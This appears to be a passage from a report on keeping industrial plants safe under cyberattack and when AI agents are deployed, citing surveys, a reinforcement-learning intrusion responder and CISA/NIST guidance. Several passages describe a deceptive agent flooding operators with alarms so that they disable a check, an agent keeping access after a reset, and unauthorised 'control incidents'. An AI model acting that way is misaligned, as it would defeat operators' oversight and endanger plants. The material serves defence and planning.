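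SANS also asked a smaller group of security leaders whether their plants would keep running if attackers compromised all their office IT. Everyone who answered said yes, with 38% expecting to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expecting to get by temporarily on manual controls. "Temporarily" could mean less than 48 hours, so the contrast with the practitioners is smaller than it looks. Still, only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical tests of their defences. They required IT security staff in 83% of their exercises for industrial incidents, but plant managers and front-line operators, who would do the manual work, in only 58%.

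All these answers are respondents' own estimates, and Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The most useful result is probably that 40% don't know, since an operator can find out by practising. Among organisations that test their recovery plans every year and fully include industrial systems in those plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Better-run organisations may do more testing, so the difference doesn't show how much the testing itself helps. The longest shutdown in the survey lasted a year, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*.

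Installing an AI agent could make manual operation harder. CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. In the SANS survey, 68% already said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create a severe risk. A plant that hands its daily work to an agent should therefore schedule shifts without it, so that staff can still run the plant manually.

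### False alarms as an attack

An adversary can stop a plant without damaging it by triggering a false alarm that shuts it down. An adversary can also hide something by setting off so many alarms that people stop looking. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, one person can deal with 48 in an eight-hour shift, and the rest go unexamined. In a test of ConfGuard, an adversary sent nearly every decision to people, and a deceptive agent might do the same to get operators to loosen the check or switch it off.

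CISA and its partners list alarm errors among the risks of AI in industrial systems because false alarms distract operators and can cause needless downtime or even safety incidents.

Operators can give adversaries less reason to trigger false alarms by matching the response to the evidence. A single reading that an adversary could falsify might justify a log entry or an alert, while a shutdown would require agreement between independent sensors. But an adversary who can silence enough of those sensors can then prevent a necessary shutdown. The two-of-three rule is a compromise between the risk of a false shutdown and the risk of a blocked one. Operators should also investigate a sudden rise in alarms before anyone changes the threshold.

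### A program that decides when to restart

Some researchers want software to choose the response, because people may be too slow. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a program to defend a small emulated plant with two water tanks, their two controllers and three supervisory computers. Every 30 seconds the program receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the component and changes its password and network address, which removes the intruder but can interrupt the plant.

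The program learns to keep its total penalty low. Each step with a corrupted tank process adds 10 points, and resetting that process adds 3. A rule that compared only these two numbers would reset the process once the chance of corruption passed 30%. The learned program also considers later steps, so it may reset a computer before the intruder reaches a tank.

Le and Stadler tested three versions against three styles of attack, including one that avoided recently reset components. The best version performed nearly as well as an idealised program that could see everything the intruder did, and in simulation it consistently beat a rule based on thresholds. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that this version's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real intruder may not fit.

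The program isn't ready to restart a real process because Le and Stadler have not yet included operational safety. The penalty for a reset is 3 points whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. The program also doesn't monitor the water, so it could miss harm done through traffic that looks normal. If an AI agent had permission to run the tanks, a reset might not remove it, because the system sends the new connection details to every component that needs them. A mass balance could supply some of the missing evidence, but somebody would still have to withdraw the agent's access.

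### Official guidance

In voluntary guidance published in December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies advise operators to set safe operating bounds for equipment and thresholds for switching from an AI system to conventional automation or manual control. They want a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses.

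The agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning protection from physical harm. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. That would rule out using a language model as the safety controller, but not as the agent the controller protects against. Operators should also update their existing safety and incident plans to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

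NIST, NSA and CISA published newer guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, in October 2026. It is also voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents, though it may apply to those who deploy them. It recommends deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automating the enforcement, and building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. It also recommends that organisations run drills, keep evidence, and verify that containment works before they let the agent resume.

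The October guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Examples include unauthorised use of physical actuators and unauthorised financial transactions. The definition excludes actions that result from an outsider's planted instructions, so it covers a deceptive agent but not a compromised one. Removing the planted text may be enough to fix a compromised agent, but a deceptive agent would still be deceptive after a restart. A physical check may not show which kind of agent set it off, so the operator needs a protected record of the agent's inputs and commands from before the alarm.
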